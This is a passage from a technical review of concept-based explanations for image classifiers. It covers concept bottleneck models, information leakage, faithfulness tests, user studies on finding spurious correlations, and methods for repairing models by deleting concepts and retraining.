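This is a harsh test, because a deliberate search can fool most neural networks with changes that would never occur in a real photograph. Raman and colleagues also ran a milder, more informative test on photographs of real birds. They covered either the body part that a concept referred to or an unrelated part, and recorded how much the concept's score changed. If the tail-color score depended on the tail, covering the tail should change it far more than covering the beak. Covering the right part changed the scores by 0.113 on average, and covering a wrong part changed them by 0.107. In a label-free model, the figures were 0.053 and 0.052. The detectors did somewhat better on photographs of everyday objects, with concepts such as bowls and spoons, where the changes were 0.144 and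 0.095.

The bird labels probably cause much of the problem. Because they are the same for every bird of a species, a detector could do well by recognizing the species and returning its usual tail color. Raman and colleagues prove more generally that if concepts are strongly enough correlated, a detector can predict one of them accurately from the others alone. In their experiments, scores became more stable when the training images contained more combinations of concepts.

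Alshami and colleagues found similar weaknesses in newer models. Their benchmark, CBM-Bench, tests six kinds of concept bottleneck model trained on labeled concepts. One test uses artificial bird images in which one attribute has been replaced with one the species does not normally have. The models detected the new attribute in only 28 to 34 percent of cases, which is worse than chance, and detected that the old one was missing in 50 to 61 percent. These results would be expected if the models had memorized each species' usual attributes.

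Another test computes a heat map for each concept and measures what share of it falls on the right part of the image. With one common heat-map method, the share was 26 to 40 percent for birds and 6 to 7 percent on Pascal-Part, a dataset of objects with labeled parts. These figures are hard to interpret on their own, because some parts are so small that even a fairly accurate heat map will fall mostly outside them, and because a different method gave 53 to 68 percent for the same bird models. The swapped attributes are better evidence because they test the score itself rather than a heat map of what influenced it.

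### When the named concepts do little of the work

CBM-Bench also measures leakage, using CTL, and purity, which is high when each true concept matches one score much better than any other. Another measure, output completeness, tracks how quickly accuracy falls as the most useful concepts are removed. On all of these, the main divide was between hard models, which pass only zeros and ones to the label predictor, and soft models, which pass graded scores. Hard models had almost no leakage and purer concepts, and their accuracy fell fastest on the birds when concepts were removed. In soft models, information about the label was spread across many scores. But hard models paid a price in accuracy:

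| Dataset | Ordinary network | Soft models | Hard models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 73% | 70–74% | 72–73% |
| Pascal-Part | 89% | 80–83% | 52–70% |
| PartImageNet | 77% | 71–75% | 9–10% |

PartImageNet has 158 classes but only 40 concepts, all coarse parts that many classes share. A classifier given the true value of every concept predicts only about 12 percent of the labels correctly. The hard models come close to that limit, but the soft models exceed it by about 60 percentage points with the same 40 concept names, so most of their accuracy must come from information that the names do not describe. On the bird data, Parisini and colleagues found that the true concepts are enough to identify every species, and the hard models lose almost no accuracy there.

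On PartImageNet, models got 98 to 99 percent of the concepts right and still depended heavily on leaked information. This casts doubt on Alshami and colleagues' suggestion that near-perfect concept accuracy limits leakage in the soft models. A user would see accurate part names and a mostly correct label, with little connection between the two.

The problem can be worse in models that take their concepts from a language model. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that the concept detector and the label predictor are both linear in several well-known designs, including the label-free one. If z is the network's internal description of an image, the detector computes W₁z and the label predictor computes W₂W₁z. The product W₂W₁ is itself a matrix, so with enough concepts the model can compute whatever an ordinary linear classifier would compute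 from z. The choice of concepts then makes little difference to accuracy.

To demonstrate this, Tapli and colleagues gave such models random strings of letters as concepts and, in another test, terms from Roman law. On a task with 100 kinds of object, accuracy was above 85 percent with both. An explanation from the second test would attribute a label to a term such as "jurisprudentes". High accuracy is therefore no evidence that a concept score tracks what its name says, though the experiment does not show that a sensible concept such as "thorns" fails to track thorns in these models. Tapli and colleagues propose adding a nonlinear step to the detector, so that poorly chosen concepts lower the accuracy and developers notice.

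Automated checks can be wrong about what a concept means. Alshami and colleagues tried an existing measure on models that discover their own concepts. The measure uses a vision-language model to describe the image patches that activate a concept most strongly. It rated the concepts as mixing different meanings, although earlier user studies had found most of them coherent. They replaced it with a measure that compares the patches visually, which agreed better with the user studies. That agreement is the main reason to prefer the new measure.

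### Faithfulness tests that random explanations can pass

A post-hoc explanation can misdescribe how the network reached its output, as Rudin warned, even if every concept in it is clear. Researchers test an explanation's faithfulness by trying to reproduce the network's output from it, using a procedure called a surrogate that turns concept scores back into a prediction. Kumar and Ahuja argue in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that earlier surrogates were so powerful that they hid the explanations' faults. One uses the concept scores to rebuild the network's internal activity and then runs the rest of the original network on it. Another trains a new neural network with about a million parameters to do the rebuilding. A person reading the explanation can't do either of these things. Both surrogates also ignore each concept's importance, which is a large part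 of the information in the explanation.

Kumar and Ahuja checked the tests with explanations whose quality they knew in advance. For a network that recognizes 101 kinds of object, they used the weights of its last layer as a perfect explanation. They then replaced the importance values with random numbers, and finally the concepts too. Scores on a sound test should fall at each step. The test that reuses the original network gave a perfect score even when the importance values were random. In one version of the test with the extra neural network, the top label matched the original network's in 9 percent of cases for the perfect explanation and 98 percent for the completely random one.

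Their own test, SURF, multiplies each concept score by its stated importance and adds the results, much as a reader might. It then compares the total with the network's output for every class, not just the most likely one. SURF gave the perfect explanation the best possible score and the random ones worse scores.

None of the seven concept-discovery methods tested was faithful with five concepts per class. A sparse autoencoder did best, placing about 20 percent of the predicted probability on the wrong classes, while the others misplaced between 38 and 93 percent. One method agreed with the network's top label 99 percent of the time but misplaced 63 percent of the probability. Its explanations would show a user which label the network chose but badly misrepresent how close the alternatives were.

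SURF is a demanding test. Most of the methods find each class's concepts using only images of that class, but SURF applies those concepts to images of every class. It also covers only the network's last layer. A method could therefore score badly and still usefully explain why the network classified an image as a zebra. But the earlier tests could not have shown that the explanation was useful either, since they could score random explanations highly.

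Another common test is to delete the most important concepts and check whether the network's accuracy falls. Kumar and Ahuja consider it unreliable because nobody knows how to delete a concept cleanly. Painting a wheel gray or setting a score to zero can disturb other concepts, and it creates inputs unlike anything the network saw in training. Accuracy may therefore fall because the input is unfamiliar, rather than because the concept is missing.

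### The case for keeping some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary, although most researchers who study leakage try to remove it. Concept lists are rarely complete, because it is impractical to label every relevant concept or foresee which ones will matter. A model cannot reliably identify reptiles, for example, if its list omits scales. Without leakage, a model can never be more accurate than its list allows, which on PartImageNet would limit accuracy to about 12 percent. Espinosa Zarlenga expects that few people would accept such a loss for a purer explanation.

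The proposal is to separate the leaked information from the named concepts. In the invented example, the model could have one score for striped wings, equal to 1 for both species, and a second, unnamed number that is 0.6 for species A and 0.9 for species B. A birdwatcher who sets the stripes to 1 then leaves the second number alone, and the prediction survives. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The unnamed part R must hold everything the input X reveals about the label Y beyond the true concepts C:

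I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).

Each concept's score must also add as much information about the label as the true concept would, so that the concept's contribution comes through the score, which a person can correct. To encourage both properties, the developer adds a training penalty for label errors that remain after all the concept scores are set to their true values.

Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on the birds, using only 22 concepts. A model with 500 extra unnamed numbers, trained with the penalty, identified 73 percent of the birds, compared with 48 percent for a model without leakage. The two models recognized the concepts about equally well, and the leaky model also did better after corrections. Its label predictor relied on much the same concepts. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the five largest weights in each model were on the same concepts, about the same overlap as between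 two non-leaky models trained from different random starts. When the leaky model was trained without the penalty, the overlap was only 2.0.

These results show that leakage does not always spoil corrections. They are weaker evidence that the leaky model is just as interpretable. Five hundred small weights can together outweigh five large ones, and the extra 25 percentage points of accuracy must come from information outside the 22 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a non-leaky model trained on an incomplete list of concepts cannot fully explain the label either. That is true of the label, but the concepts in a non-leaky model fully explain its prediction, even when the prediction is wrong.

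Another of the experiments suggests that successful corrections are weak evidence of what a score means. Espinosa Zarlenga assigned one internal number to each of the 22 concepts in an ordinary network that was never trained to recognize them. With the same penalty, overwriting those numbers with true concept values improved the predictions. The numbers tracked the concepts to some extent, but less well than in the models trained to recognize them.

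Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, then proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) that the two conditions do not guarantee safe corrections. A correct change to a concept can increase the error by any amount, even if the second condition holds exactly and the first as closely as one likes. Suppose a detector tends to miss stripes in blurred photographs, and an unnamed number encodes the blur. The label predictor may learn to add something for the missed stripes whenever a photograph is blurred. If a person then corrects the stripe score, the model counts the stripes twice.

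Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that no property of the scores alone can guarantee good corrections, because the outcome also depends on how the label predictor uses the scores. The proof therefore contradicts the original argument less than it may seem to. The experiments matter more in practice. People rarely correct every concept, so Verghese and colleagues trained models on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. With the penalty in place, correcting all 50 reduced the average error slightly, but in 91 percent of the orders the error was at some point higher than with no corrections. Adding a further penalty for harmful corrections reduced this to 51 percent.

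The increases were small on average, and the further penalty cut the largest ones by 93 percent with almost no change in accuracy. Errors on individual photographs can still be larger than the average, and a person who stops after three corrections can't tell whether this is one of the bad points. Verghese and colleagues also found more harm when the concept list left out more of what mattered for the label, and Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage necessary in that situation.

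If the defense of leakage is right, the debugging claim is still partly true. People could still correct single predictions, provided that developers train the model for partial corrections and test it on them. Finding the cause of a repeated error would be harder, because a developer can read the 22 named scores but not the 500 unnamed numbers, and a spurious correlation could be in either.

Concept-based explanations could still improve transparency for people who use a model to help them decide. A doctor may decide better with an accurate model and a partial explanation than with a less accurate model and a complete one, and an experiment could settle this without measuring leakage. The case is weaker for people the model makes decisions about. A loan applicant might disprove every listed reason and still be refused because of something the named concepts don't cover.

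Leakage weakens the fairness claim most. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that it may help a model learn shortcuts that treat groups unfairly, but sets the problem aside because all deep networks share it. A concept layer was supposed to improve on other deep networks by restricting what can influence the label, and 500 unnamed numbers remove most of that restriction. Such a model might still be more accurate, and so make fewer errors for the group it serves worst, but an ordinary network could offer the same advantage.

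## Whether concepts help people find faults they did not expect

Suppose a model that grades arthritis in knee X-rays has learned to rely on a hospital tag in the corner of the image, because most of the severe cases in its training data came from one hospital. A developer who suspects this can collect pictures of tags, compute a concept activation vector for "tag" and test whether the model depends on it. Otherwise she has no reason to collect them, and would probably test bone spurs and joint space instead, since radiologists look at those. She could well find that the model responds to both.

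Confirming a suspected fault is therefore a different task from discovering an unexpected one. Explanations matter less for confirming a fault, because anyone who suspects the tag can paste it onto other X-rays and see whether the grades change. A developer who suspects nothing needs an explanation more, and the claim that concepts help with debugging is most interesting in her case.

### What a list of concepts leaves out

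The overall score for a concept activation vector is the fraction of a class's images on which the model responds to the concept, not how strongly it responds, and each concept is tested separately. A model that depends mostly on the tag could therefore still score 0.9 for bone spurs and 0.8 for a narrowed joint. The scores do not add up to a fixed total, so a reader cannot tell from them that a concept is missing.

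A concept bottleneck model predicts the label only from the listed concepts, but a concept's score can also carry information about the tag, a problem called leakage. Suppose the detector raises the bone-spur score whenever the tag is in the image. The developer then finds a sensible weight on bone spurs and high bone-spur scores for patients from that hospital. If most of those patients really have bone spurs, the scores will usually be right, and she has little reason to look further.

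A longer list of concepts helps only if it includes the fault. For example, a language model asked for the most important features of severe arthritis will list clinical signs, not hospital tags. Methods that discover concepts automatically don't need a list, but they typically return groups of image patches, and someone still has to work out what the patches have in common and whether the model should use it.

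### Faults planted in X-rays

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested explanations on models in which they had planted faults. One of the researchers was Been Kim, who had helped to introduce concept activation vectors. The team used hand X-rays, from which a model estimates how mature a child's bones are, as well as knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In each training set, they gave the images of one class an artifact, either a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background.

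To confirm that a model relied on the artifact, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes. They counted a model as faulty if more than 85 percent of its predictions then switched to the class with the artifact. For a model to count as normal, less than 10 percent of its predictions could switch for any of the three artifacts.

The researchers compared heat maps, concept activation vectors and rankings of the training images that most influenced a prediction. They used three measures of reliability:

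- *Known-signal detection* is how well the explanation of a faulty model points to the artifact when the artifact is in the image.
- *Cause for concern* compares the explanations of a faulty and a normal model on images without the artifact. If they look alike, nothing would alert a developer who doesn't know what to look for.
- *False alarm* makes the same comparison on images with the artifact, because some explanations highlight a tag even when the model ignores it.

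Heat maps are scored by similarity, and the researchers treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. On the hand X-rays, four heat-map methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 at pointing to a known tag, but only 0.13 to 0.21 for the blur. They also raised false alarms, since even for normal models, the maps of tagged images had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to a map marking only the tag.

On images without the tag, the maps of faulty and normal models had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for the fourth. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not reveal an unknown fault, but they use a scale on which most of these similarities are weak, so the maps did differ. A better reason for the conclusion is that a developer has no normal model to compare with the faulty one, so she cannot know that its maps look unusual.

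The concept activation vectors gave a clearer result. The clinical concepts for the hand X-rays were six regions that radiologists inspect, including the finger joints and the wrist. When the researchers also tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, the scores showed that the faulty models depended on them. The scores did not detect the blur even when the researchers tested for it. With only the clinical concepts, a statistical test found no difference in scores between faulty and normal models for any of the artifacts. Such a test can miss small differences, but a developer reading the scores would probably miss them too. Concept scores did raise fewer false alarms than heat maps.

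Rankings of training images also depended on prior knowledge. For a tagged X-ray, the most influential training images of a faulty model included more tagged ones, but to learn from this, a developer would have to choose a tagged X-ray to examine and then notice the tags. The researchers also tried the first step of ACE, a method that cuts images into segments and groups similar ones into concepts. It isolated the tag in only 25 percent of the images they tried and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

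They then ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
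|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the group that saw concept scores rejected the faulty model, and only when given a warning. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that concept scores help only people who already know about the fault.

The warning may instead have made people stricter about both models, rather than better at telling them apart. With concept scores, the faulty model's median rating was one point below the normal model's whether or not people had been warned. If so, concept scores gave even the unwarned participants some reason for doubt, though heat maps did too. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this, and a rating of 3 does not show that anyone had found the artifact.

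### Explanations against plain predictions

Developers can also look for faults by sorting images by the model's predictions and checking for patterns. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, compared this method with two kinds of explanation. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks. "Peekies" have legs tucked in toward the middle of the body, and "Stretchies" have legs that extend outward. When the legs were ambiguous, color gave a clue, because Stretchies were more often red. Stretchies with clearly extended legs also tended to have rounder blocks. The background and the animal's posture were unrelated to the species.

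A network learned to classify the animals with 96.7 percent accuracy. The researchers changed one attribute at a time and confirmed that the network relied mainly on the legs, less on color and still less on shape. They recruited 240 people online, all with an academic degree, and kept 192 after excluding those who had misunderstood the task or copied their answers. Participants judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network.

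One group saw only 50 pictures, sorted into five columns from "very certain Peeky" to "very certain Stretchy", and answered 80.8 percent of the questions correctly. A second group saw pictures gradually altered to change the prediction and did about equally well, at 84.5 percent. The third group saw five automatically discovered concepts, each illustrated by example pictures with highlighted regions, and answered only 32.2 percent correctly.

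Guessing would have produced 50 percent, so the concepts misled people. About 81 percent of this group thought the background was relevant, and more than half thought the legs were irrelevant. The highlighted regions often covered the whole animal, so participants could not tell from them whether its color, shape or posture mattered. Many participants had expected the method to mark a relevant feature completely and consistently.

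The study may understate how useful concept-based explanations can be, because its concepts were extracted automatically, had no names, and correlated only weakly with the network's output (0.21 to 0.34). Sixt and colleagues designed the pictures to be difficult for methods that highlight regions, and predicted before the study that the concepts would do worse than the sorted pictures. A named concept such as "red animal" would have been much easier to use, but somebody would first have had to think of color. The participants also had more help than a developer facing an unknown fault, because the questions named all five attributes.

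Better methods for finding concepts automatically can help. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) tested their own method, CRAFT, on a classifier that used a spurious correlation to tell huskies from wolves. Participants studied examples of the classifier's decisions, then predicted its decisions on new images. Over three sessions, their accuracy was 56 to 66 percent without explanations, 69 to 73 percent with ACE, 78 to 86 percent with the best heat-map method, and 91 to 97 percent with CRAFT.

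On a harder task, where a classifier had to distinguish two species of fox, people did slightly worse with CRAFT than without it. Colin, Fel and colleagues, who developed the test in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), had found that heat maps did not help on that task either. The husky result is still a large improvement over plain predictions, so Sixt and colleagues' result does not apply to every automatic method. But someone can learn to predict a biased classifier without realizing that its rule is a fault.

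People using concept explanations do well when they know exactly what to look for. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) trained one image classifier to rely on a thick black border and another to ignore it. They told participants about the border and asked whether it had affected the prediction. The 25 people who saw concept explanations answered correctly 89 percent of the time when it had and 73 percent of the time when it had not. The best heat-map group scored 75 and 53 percent.

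The group that felt most confident had seen heat maps from another method and performed at about chance level. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that knowing about the border may have affected the results.

### Seeing a fault without objecting to it

People may not recognize a fault even when an explanation reveals it. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, Müller (2025) showed 33 people the decisions of a simulated railway safety system, which labeled photographs of people near the tracks as showing a dangerous situation or not. Participants then saw five image snippets that supposedly showed what the system had detected, and rated its performance from 0 to 100.

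| What the snippets had in common with the photograph | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Position relative to the tracks and action | 63 |
| Position, with the same wrong action in every snippet | 57 |
| Position, with varied actions | 55 |
| Action, with varied positions | 40 |
| Only a surface feature, such as red clothing | 32 |

Participants clearly noticed when the system seemed to ignore where the person was, but they didn't distinguish between a system that sensibly generalized across actions and one that consistently got the action wrong.

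Whether participants agreed with the system's decision affected their ratings even more. When they agreed, they gave the system 44 to 51 points even if the snippets matched only in something like clothing. When they disagreed, they gave it only 33 to 41 points for snippets that matched in both position and action. Müller had left them free to decide how much correct answers should count, so this was not a mistake. But a model with a spurious correlation gives mostly correct answers on data like its training data, so people who judge it mainly by its answers may forgive the wrong reasons.

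*When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) also varied the background in a follow-up with 59 people. If all five concept images repeat the background of the original photograph, the system is apparently using the background to judge danger and may fail elsewhere. The introductory video had warned participants that concept images can be too similar and explained why this matters.

Participants preferred systems that kept the person's distance from the tracks consistent (60 points compared with 49), and they also preferred consistent directions and actions. A repeated background made no significant difference (55 points compared with 54). Only five people rated systems with a repeated background at least five points lower, while 14 rated them at least five points higher. When the concept images varied in distance, repeating the background improved the average rating, so people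 rated a system higher when it seemed to rely on scenery instead of distance.

These ratings are indirect evidence because nobody asked the participants which features the system used, so they may have noticed the background and thought it harmless. They were also lay people judging a simulated system, and railway experts or developers might be more critical. On the other hand, the repetition was unusually obvious. A real model's concept images might all show rural areas or sunny weather, which would be harder to spot.

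### Eight experts with a tool for changing concepts

Developers might discover more if they could experiment with a model's concepts. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, gave eight machine-learning researchers and engineers a tool for doing this with CLIP. The tool ranks the features of a sparse autoencoder by their influence on a prediction, describes each one and shows images that activate it strongly. The user can then move a slider m, which changes the feature's activity a to

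a′ = a(1 + m).

A setting of −1 switches the feature off, and a setting of 1 doubles it. The tool then recomputes the prediction.

The experts worked on two faults. In one, words written on an image misled the model about what the image showed. In the other, replacing a man with a woman shifted the predicted job toward a lower-status one. Seven of the eight experts recognized the problem with the text, and all eight recognized the gender bias. All eight corrected both predictions, taking an average of 2.1 attempts for the text and 1.5 for the gender bias. One expert corrected the text error on the fourth attempt without identifying the problem, so people can correct a prediction without understanding the fault.

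The tasks were also easy. The correct label appeared next to each image, so the experts knew when a prediction was wrong, and the misleading words and the change of gender were obvious. One participant asked for a case that people "genuinely could not figure out on their own". Practice may explain part of the participants' progress, because everyone looked at the explanations before getting the slider and there was no comparison group without the tool.

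Interviews with eight people cannot establish a success rate. Even if only 69 percent of such experts could correct an error like these, all eight would succeed about one time in twenty. Interviews can, however, show how people work and where they get confused. Seven of the experts tried switching off suspicious features, and only two tried strengthening helpful ones. Six came to base their trust on how the model responded to their changes. Only one understood exactly what the slider did. Several doubted that a correction made on one image would carry over to others, but that doubt concerns repairing faults rather than finding them.

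### Finding faults without a hint

Aside from audits of language models with planted faults, none of these experiments shows that people find more unsuspected faults with concept explanations than by looking through a model's predictions. Adebayo and colleagues come closest to a positive result, but their participants who had not been warned only became less favorable toward the faulty model, without clearly rejecting it. The husky experiment shows that concepts can teach people an unfamiliar rule, but not that people would object to the rule or look for one in a model that seemed to work.

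None of the experiments used a concept bottleneck model, either. Such a model's short list of named scores might be easier to understand than highlighted patches, and a developer might notice when a score was wrong for an image. But she would need a reason to examine that image, and the score's name might mislead her about the cause.

Researchers have used concept methods to find faults that nobody had planted. Achtibat and colleagues noticed that a network was using faint watermarks to recognize safes. They traced the responsible part of the network and found that it also helped to recognize whistles, mops and can openers in watermarked photographs. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a search through 10,000 training examples for a language model, which revealed an odd link between math questions and answers containing "I hope it is correct". These cases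 show that such discoveries are possible, but they come from experts using tools they know well. The experts report what they found, but not what they missed or how long a simpler search would have taken.

Some newer methods automate more of the search. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) looks for features that a model relies on for a class even though they rarely appear with it. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) has an AI agent propose possible biases in a classifier and test them. Automation could help find faults that no developer would think of. *ConceptScope* (2025) reports previously unrecognized biases in ImageNet, but it can find only concepts that CLIP represents, and it performs worse on specialized images of emotions and textures.

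Someone also has to decide which of the discovered features are faults. The part of the network that responded to watermarks also responded to a puma's whiskers and spider-web threads, which are good evidence for their classes.

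## Whether marking a concept as wrong repairs the model

A developer who finds that her model relies on a hospital tag still has to correct the model. With an ordinary network, she would need new data or more training. A concept layer seems to offer a quicker fix, since she can overwrite a concept's score or delete the concept without changing anything else.

### Correcting one image

In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a model labeled a photograph "barbershop" because its score for "a sign that says barbershop" was high, although the photograph showed no such sign. The simplest repair, setting that score to zero, corrected the label for that photograph, but whatever had raised the score would raise it again in similar photographs.

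This may be good enough for a doctor who looks at every patient's scan anyway. A developer usually wants a change that works without someone checking each input. The obvious one to try is setting the concept's weight to zero for every input.

### Why deleting a concept can fail

Suppose a model distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds in its training photographs were on water. In this invented example, it computes the probability of a waterbird as

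sigmoid(3 · sea + 3 · harbor + 0.5 · webbed feet − 2).

A landbird photographed in a harbor scores 1 for "sea", 1 for "harbor" and 0 for "webbed feet". The weighted sum is 4, and the model calls it a waterbird with a probability of 0.98. When the developer deletes "sea", the sum falls to 1 and the probability to 0.73. The label is still wrong because "harbor" carries much the same information. She then deletes "harbor" as well. The model had learned almost nothing about birds, so even a duck with plainly visible webbed feet now gets a sum of −1.5 and a probability of 0.18, and the model calls every bird a landbird.

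In a real model, the leftover signal can be harder to see than a concept called "harbor", because it could leak into the score for webbed feet.

In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case of a model that had learned little besides the wrong concept. They trained a linear model to recognize five classes, including beds. Most of the training beds had cats on them, while the test beds had dogs. The model recognized 78 percent of the test beds, but after the researchers deleted the "cat" concept, it recognized none. Although the test beds had no cats, the deletion probably mattered because CLIP gives most pictures some score for "cat", especially pictures of other pets, and that score had made up a large part of the total for "bed".

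They tried six such shifts. Deleting the misleading concepts lowered the linear model's accuracy in five and left it unchanged in one. Their own nonlinear model lost less accuracy and still recognized 82 percent of the beds, but deletion rarely improved it either.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. After deleting a concept, they scale up the remaining weights for that class so that the total weight stays the same. If the deleted weight was 3 and the two remaining weights are 1, each is multiplied by 1 + 3/2 = 2.5. In ten tests where the researchers already knew which concept was misleading, average accuracy rose from 65.6 to 68.6 percent with deletion alone and to 75.0 percent with rescaling. Fine-tuning on images from the new setting raised it to 85.9 percent.

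### Thirty people choosing what to delete

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested whether people could pick the concepts to delete. They built nine scenarios in which one class changed between training and test. In one, every training image of a keyboard also showed a cat, but the test images of keyboards did not. They recruited 30 volunteers from among machine-learning practitioners and researchers. For each scenario, the volunteers saw the class to improve and the ten concepts that counted most toward it, then marked the concepts to delete. They saw no accuracy figures until they had finished all nine scenarios.

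| Edit | Accuracy on the changed class |
|---|---|
| None | 62.0% |
| Random deletion of as many concepts | 60.4% |
| Deletion by the volunteers | 71.9% |
| Greedy deletion, guided by test accuracy | 74.0% |
| Fine-tuning on images from the new setting | 82.4% |

The volunteers took an average of 34 seconds per scenario and deleted between three and four concepts. Their deletions improved the model about half as much as fine-tuning did, without needing any images from the new setting. They came close to the greedy method, which repeatedly deleted whichever of the ten concepts helped most. They also helped more than random deletion, so the benefit came from people's choices and not just from having fewer concepts.

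Each of the 30 volunteers raised average accuracy across the scenarios, but only eight raised it in every scenario. Accuracy on keyboards rose from 52 to 79 percent, while accuracy on televisions, which had appeared with fireplaces in training, rose only from 42 to 46 percent.

Another group repeated the study and did not get the same result. Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues report in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) that their models' accuracy fell from 82.2 percent to 73.3 percent after people deleted concepts. Random deletion gave 74.1 percent and greedy deletion 74.7 percent. Deleting a concept already known to be misleading hardly changed accuracy, with or without rescaling.

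Greedy deletion also did harm, so poor choices by the participants cannot explain this. The models in the replication may have had less to repair. The two studies may also have measured different things, since 82.2 percent is closer to the original models' accuracy on all five classes than to their accuracy on the changed class. Midavaine and colleagues also had to work around missing code and details. The linear models of Bénard and colleagues, which started at 85 percent, also got worse. Together, the three studies suggest that deletion can help a model that a misleading concept has badly damaged, but often hurts one that was already doing fairly well.

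### Changing the training data as well

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) presents CBDebug, a method in which deleting concepts is only the first step. A person marks the concepts that should not matter, and a program deletes them. The program then alters the training data to weaken the link between those concepts and the label, and retrains the model.

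The main test of CBDebug uses Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. About 95 percent of the 4,795 training images show a bird on its usual background. CBDebug first runs every training image through the concept detector and records the scores for the marked concepts, such as "beach" and "forest". These scores serve as rough background labels, so nobody has to label the backgrounds by hand.

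The next step gives each image a weight. The program copies the list of concept scores and labels, then shuffles the labels in the copy, which breaks any link between background and species. A classifier learns to tell the real pairs from the shuffled ones. If η is its estimate of the probability that a pair came from the shuffled copy, the weight is

u = η / (1 − η).

This example of the effect uses the real image counts but assumes a classifier that recognizes backgrounds perfectly. Of the dataset's 4,795 images, 1,113 show waterbirds and 3,554 have land backgrounds. If species and background were unrelated, there would be about 1,113 × 3,554 / 4,795 = 825 waterbirds on land, but there are only 56. The classifier would therefore estimate η as 825 / (825 + 56) = 0.936 for these 56 images, and each would get a weight of 825 / 56 = 14.7. The same calculation for the other groups gives the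 ideal weights in the table below. The last column has the average weights that Enouen and Galhotra obtained from one participant's choices.

| Group | Real images | Expected after shuffling | Ideal weight | Actual average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,729 | 0.78 | 1.1 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 953 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 825 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 288 | 0.27 | 0.6 |

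The actual weights are less extreme, probably because the concept scores indicate the background only roughly. The weights weaken the shortcut but don't remove it. Before weighting, 5 percent of the waterbirds and 95 percent of the landbirds were on land. The actual weights change these shares to about 40 and 88 percent, whereas the ideal weights would make both 74 percent.

Very large weights on a few images can make training unstable, so CBDebug also alters some of the other images. It subtracts each weight from the largest one, rescales the results to run from 0 to 1, and squares them to get the probability of altering each image. A typical waterbird on water has a low weight, so CBDebug is likely to alter it. It might blend the image with a picture of bamboo, in a ratio of three to one, and keep the label "waterbird". For a prototype network, CBDebug pastes in patches that show the marked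 concepts.

Finally, the model trains again on the weighted and altered images. This retraining updates only the linear label predictor in the post-hoc model, but it updates the whole prototype network.

### Results with six users

Six computer science graduate students marked concepts in both kinds of model, for Waterbirds and for a task with cats and dogs in which the indoor or outdoor setting predicted the animal. Enouen and Galhotra measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and setting where the model does worst. The figures after ± are standard deviations across three trained models in the first row and six sessions in the others.

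| Method | Post-hoc, birds | Post-hoc, cats and dogs | Prototype, birds | Prototype, cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 84.5 ± 2.2 | 71.9 ± 2.7 | 52.4 ± 2.0 |
| Deletion | 13.9 ± 15.8 | 73.9 ± 15.0 | 74.4 ± 2.2 | 55.0 ± 2.6 |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 33.2 ± 6.4 | 84.4 ± 2.7 | 72.5 ± 1.0 | 53.3 ± 2.1 |
| Reweighting without altered images | 55.6 ± 15.2 | 87.3 ± 1.8 | 74.2 ± 4.8 | 56.1 ± 1.3 |
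| CBDebug | 51.9 ± 16.2 | 89.3 ± 1.3 | 79.4 ± 4.3 | 57.3 ± 3.1 |

Deleting concepts hurt the post-hoc models and helped the prototype networks slightly. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that the number of concepts made the difference. The post-hoc models used only 10 to 30, while the prototype networks used 100 to 200 and so had more left to rely on after a deletion.

Ordinary retraining did little because the data still contained the shortcut. After people had removed background concepts, the retrained bird model began using "water" and "bamboo". In the cat and dog task, "bedroom" replaced "bookcase" among the most important concepts for cats. After CBDebug, the five most important concepts for each kind of bird all described birds. Similarly, when Bénard and colleagues kept only the bird concepts on Waterbirds and retrained a linear model in the ordinary way, its accuracy on waterbirds on land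 rose only from 22 to 35 percent. *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a way to approximate retraining without a concept using less computation, but a good approximation of ordinary retraining would presumably have the same weakness.

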